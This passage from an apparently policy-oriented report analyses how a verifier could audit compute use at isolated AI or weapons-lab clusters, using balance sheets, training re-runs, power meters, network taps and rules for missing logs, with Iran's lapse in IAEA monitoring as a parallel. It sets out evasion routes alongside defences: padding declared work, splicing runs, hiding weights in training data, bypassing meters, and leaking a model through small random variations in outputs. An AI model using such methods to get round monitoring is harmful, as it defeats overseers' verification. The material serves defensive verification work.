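These figures are invented. The verifier assumes 40% utilisation, but the operator achieved just under 39%. The verifier therefore accepts 13,000 fewer chip-days for the training run than the operator declared, even though the operator is probably telling the truth.

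The verifier can compare the reported number of routine failures with a published rate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 430 failures in 90 days. If each took an eight-chip server offline for a day, the total loss would be about 3,500 chip-days. An operator that reported 2,000 failures would need to explain why it had so many more than expected.

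The unexplained remainder is 34,000 chip-days, or 3.8% of capacity. At full speed, that is enough for 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 5.9 × 10^24 in 8-bit, both below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

If the operator had secretly used all the time attributed to the failed rack and the restart, it would have gained only about 3% of the threshold. The idle time matters far more. If the operator had secretly used that time, it would have had 126,200 chip-days, enough for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed. The physics simulations alone could hide a run of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier should spend most of its effort on these large, routine entries.

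### Testing the declared work

#### Training

Shavit's weight snapshots give the verifier something to compare with the declared training run. The operator supplies a transcript of the run, which includes the code, the data in the order the model saw it, the random seeds and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). Then:

1. The verifier picks snapshot hashes at random, and the operator produces the matching memory copies.
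2. For each copy, the verifier finds the checkpoints before and after it in the transcript.
3. A trusted machine re-runs the training from the earlier checkpoint.
4. The verifier checks that the re-run passes through the weights in the snapshot and ends close to the later checkpoint.

A snapshot that matches no declared run suggests an undeclared run. The match won't be perfect even for an honest operator, because GPUs don't always repeat a calculation identically. Baker and colleagues note that in some training experiments this variation looked small compared with the signs of cheating.

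The verifier can also re-run segments that have no snapshot. If the operator invented 5% of the declared run, re-running 45 randomly chosen segments would give a 90% chance of hitting an invented one. But with 10,000 checkpoints, each segment would take about 35 chip-days, so a trusted cluster of 128 H100s would need 12 days to re-run 45 of them. Finishing within the three days that the earlier deadline allowed for analysis would take about 520 chips. Saving checkpoints more often would shorten the segments, but 10,000 checkpoints at half a terabyte each already take up 5 petabytes. These are original calculations.

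A successful re-run proves that the declared steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the operator followed them. An operator could splice together pieces of different runs, and a random sample would probably miss the few joins. It could also hide finished weights in the "training data" and write code that copies them into the model. Baker and colleagues discuss defences such as requiring random starting weights and a random data order, running tests that take little compute on every segment, and checking that the model remembers the data it saw most recently. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences, and a random data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning that generates its data during training.

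Padding is a more direct threat to the balance sheet. An operator could claim to have run the same job twice, or submit code full of calculations that it never carried out. If the declared 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP included padding equal to a quarter of the genuine work, the operator would gain about 69,000 chip-days for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting duplicate jobs and using automated searches of the code to find useless calculations, which they consider harder to catch than duplicates.

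#### Inference and simulations

The verifier can check inference by re-running a random sample of prompts and comparing the answers. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, partly because computers round their sums and GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order. Baker and colleagues think operators can remove these differences by recording the random seeds, keeping the same prompts grouped together and using whole-number arithmetic. But a dishonest operator could still declare inference whose answers it had produced with less compute.

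For physics simulations, the verifier could re-run the steps between two saved states. At a weapons laboratory, the code and the states are likely to be secret, so the re-run would have to happen inside the site, on a machine that releases only a verdict. Baker and colleagues remark that an AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations would look suspicious, but the verifier doesn't have that clue at a weapons laboratory, where physics simulations are normal. Moving the simulations to ordinary processors would solve the problem, because they would no longer use any of the chip-hours being accounted for.

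#### Power

Baker and colleagues describe converting electricity use into a number of operations and comparing that number with the declared work. The operator's software may repeat some calculations during training, because recomputing a result can be faster than fetching a stored one. The verifier therefore has to cap how much repetition it will accept, or the operator could pass off hidden work as repeats.

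One power reading can also fit several jobs. Suppose a reading on one server could mean 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while a reading on another could mean 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare job A on the first server and job B on the second, for 100 operations each, but swap the jobs and do 200 on each. To prevent this, the verifier would have to reject declarations that assign jobs to servers so inefficiently. Even then, Kimpson and colleagues' A100 tests suggest that an operator could hide a lot of work in the conversion from power to operations.

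The same meters could check claimed idle time as well as claimed outages, because the verifier only needs to know whether a server was busy. One meter on each of the 1,250 servers would be enough. The operator could bypass the meters with hidden cables or an unmetered generator, so inspectors would have to look for both and compare the readings with the cooling equipment and the heat coming off the building.

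### Network taps and the low-trust design

Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps that hash all traffic between a cluster and the outside. The taps also overwrite spare fields in the data packets and release the packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't hide messages in them. A passive splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives.

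Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a larger system built around these taps. Confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. When the verifier challenges some of the hashes, the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated room on its own premises. The room holds at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster re-runs the work, and nothing leaves the room unless their verdicts agree. If the operator can't produce data that fits a hash, it fails the challenge. If a re-run gives a different result, somebody has to investigate whether the cause was a false declaration or a technical fault.

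In the draft, Cankaya expects that checking only a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, won't catch covert development. A balance sheet is still the natural way to check a rule defined by a FLOP total. Checking a rule about which models a site may run would require evidence about individual jobs, which the taps could supply.

#### Is an air-gapped site easier to tap?

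In some ways it is. The site has few or no cables to the outside and no customer traffic. The design also assumes that somebody guards the building and watches for radio signals. A classified site probably does this already, although the guards work for the operator.

Sending the hashes out is harder. In both designs the verifier receives them over a fibre link and notes the time, but an air-gapped site would have to store them in a sealed recorder until an inspector came. Cankaya leaves open where the verifier's end of the link should be and suggests it might be inside the facility.

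The bigger problem is that the results of a secret job may never need to leave the building. At a weapons laboratory, the people who want the results work inside, so a tap on the data lines leaving the building would detect nothing.

If the tap sits between the cluster and the rest of the building, an undeclared model's answers to staff would pass through it, and a re-run with the declared model wouldn't reproduce them. But an operator could train a model, leave it in the cluster's own storage and use it after monitoring ended. Even the monitored answers could carry hidden data in their small random variations, at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster would take 46 days.

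Cankaya describes a possible way to rule out a hidden model that stays inside the cluster. The verifier fills a machine's memory and disks with random data, then asks for random pieces of it against a tight deadline. If the machine can return them all in time, it has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the memory would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours. Engineers have only begun testing the method.

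### Late, missing and broken logs

No published source sets rules for gaps in compute records from an offline site. The rules below are original but borrow two ideas from Baker and colleagues: a response that becomes stronger as doubt increases, and a safety margin set at half the real limit.

| Problem | Response | How the verifier counts the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Records are late | Grace period of three days | Not counted during the grace period, then at peak speed |
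| Records are missing | Explanation within seven days, backed by power readings or repair notes | At peak speed until the verifier accepts the explanation |
| Chain is broken or a signature fails | Immediate inspection, with no grace period | At peak speed from the last good record |
| Unexplained total passes half the threshold | Inspection, more re-runs and staff interviews | At peak speed in the fastest number format |

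A three-day grace period would cut the example cluster's collection interval from 14 days to 11. The grace period could be longer under a law that only requires notification.

Counting gaps at peak speed means the verifier doesn't have to decide immediately whether the operator is lying, and it gives the operator a good reason to keep a second copy of its records. On the balance sheet above, the unexplained time is 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, which is over half the threshold, so inspectors would visit the site. They could look for surviving snapshot hashes on the 1,500 chips and interview the technicians who dealt with the storage fault. If they could explain half of the lost records, the total would drop to 4.1 × 10^24 and they could end the investigation, though the verifier would still carry the total forward to the next quarter.

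One accident can put a large site over the threshold on paper. If a cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips lost two days of records, the gap would count as 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP even at the chips' 16-bit speed. Exceeding the threshold this way should therefore lead to an inspection, and a penalty should require more evidence. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would allow some or all of the operator's clusters to be paused, but they warn of the economic cost.

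Chips could also be designed to stop working unless the verifier renews their licence, but operators of sensitive sites are unlikely to accept outside control over whether their machines run.

### False alarms and missed violations

Most alarms would be false because most operators would be honest most of the time. Suppose 100 isolated clusters each submit records four times a year, and 1% of honest batches set off an alarm. Over ten years, the verifier would investigate honest operators about 40 times. If one operator cheated once in that time, at most one of about 41 investigations would involve actual cheating.

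Still, four extra investigations a year is few compared with the 2,600 scheduled visits that one hundred clusters like the example would already need. The verifier can therefore investigate readily, but a wrong accusation against a government does much more damage than an unnecessary investigation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, and expects an agreement to collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation.

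If an operator knows that the verifier will blame every anomaly on broken equipment, it can break equipment deliberately to hide a violation. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to find its usual false alarms and agreeing on an investigation procedure that attributes each anomaly to either technical error or deliberate cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that an operator can't build up a serious violation from several small, deniable ones.

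A notification law can survive an occasional missed violation, so its verifier can set a higher bar for investigation than one enforcing a ban.

### Iran: when the monitoring stops

The IAEA's withdrawal from Iran in June 2025 led to a much longer gap. Its inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily until Israel and the United States attacked several nuclear sites. Some returned under an agreement signed in Cairo that September, but Iran stopped implementing it after the UN reimposed sanctions, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. War broke out again in February 2026. By November, inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power plant, and the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

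On 13 November 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), inspectors can't verify the location or state of 440.9 kg of this uranium, or the location of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. If the 440.9 kg is all enriched to 60% uranium-235, it contains about ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that material had been diverted, which is a much weaker statement than finding that it had.

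The agency also has incomplete information about the facilities. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Inspectors have never been inside the plant, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). For an AI cluster, the equivalent would be a shipment of chips that arrived just before inspections stopped. The verifier would no longer know the cluster's total capacity, which is the starting figure for the chip-hour accounts.

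To rebuild a baseline, the IAEA wants Iran to submit a special report on the location and condition of its nuclear material and the damaged facilities, which inspectors could then check on site. Grossi has also proposed "gradual measures" that would allow inspectors to return. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in mid-November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a plant's physical inventory, which the agency calls "time consuming and costly".

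An AI cluster would be harder to bring back under monitoring, because recounting the chips wouldn't show what they had computed. Over the 17 months between the first attacks and Grossi's report, the example cluster could have done 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or 4.5 × 10^26 at full speed. Both figures exceed every threshold in the EU, California and New York.

The inspectors could still restart the accounting by counting the chips, fitting new seals, filling the memory and disks with random data, and opening a new chain of records. That would erase any partly trained model from the machines, but not a copy stored elsewhere. Unless the operator could supply transcripts and surviving snapshots for the missing 17 months, the verifier would have to treat any model from the site as possibly over the threshold and test it directly.
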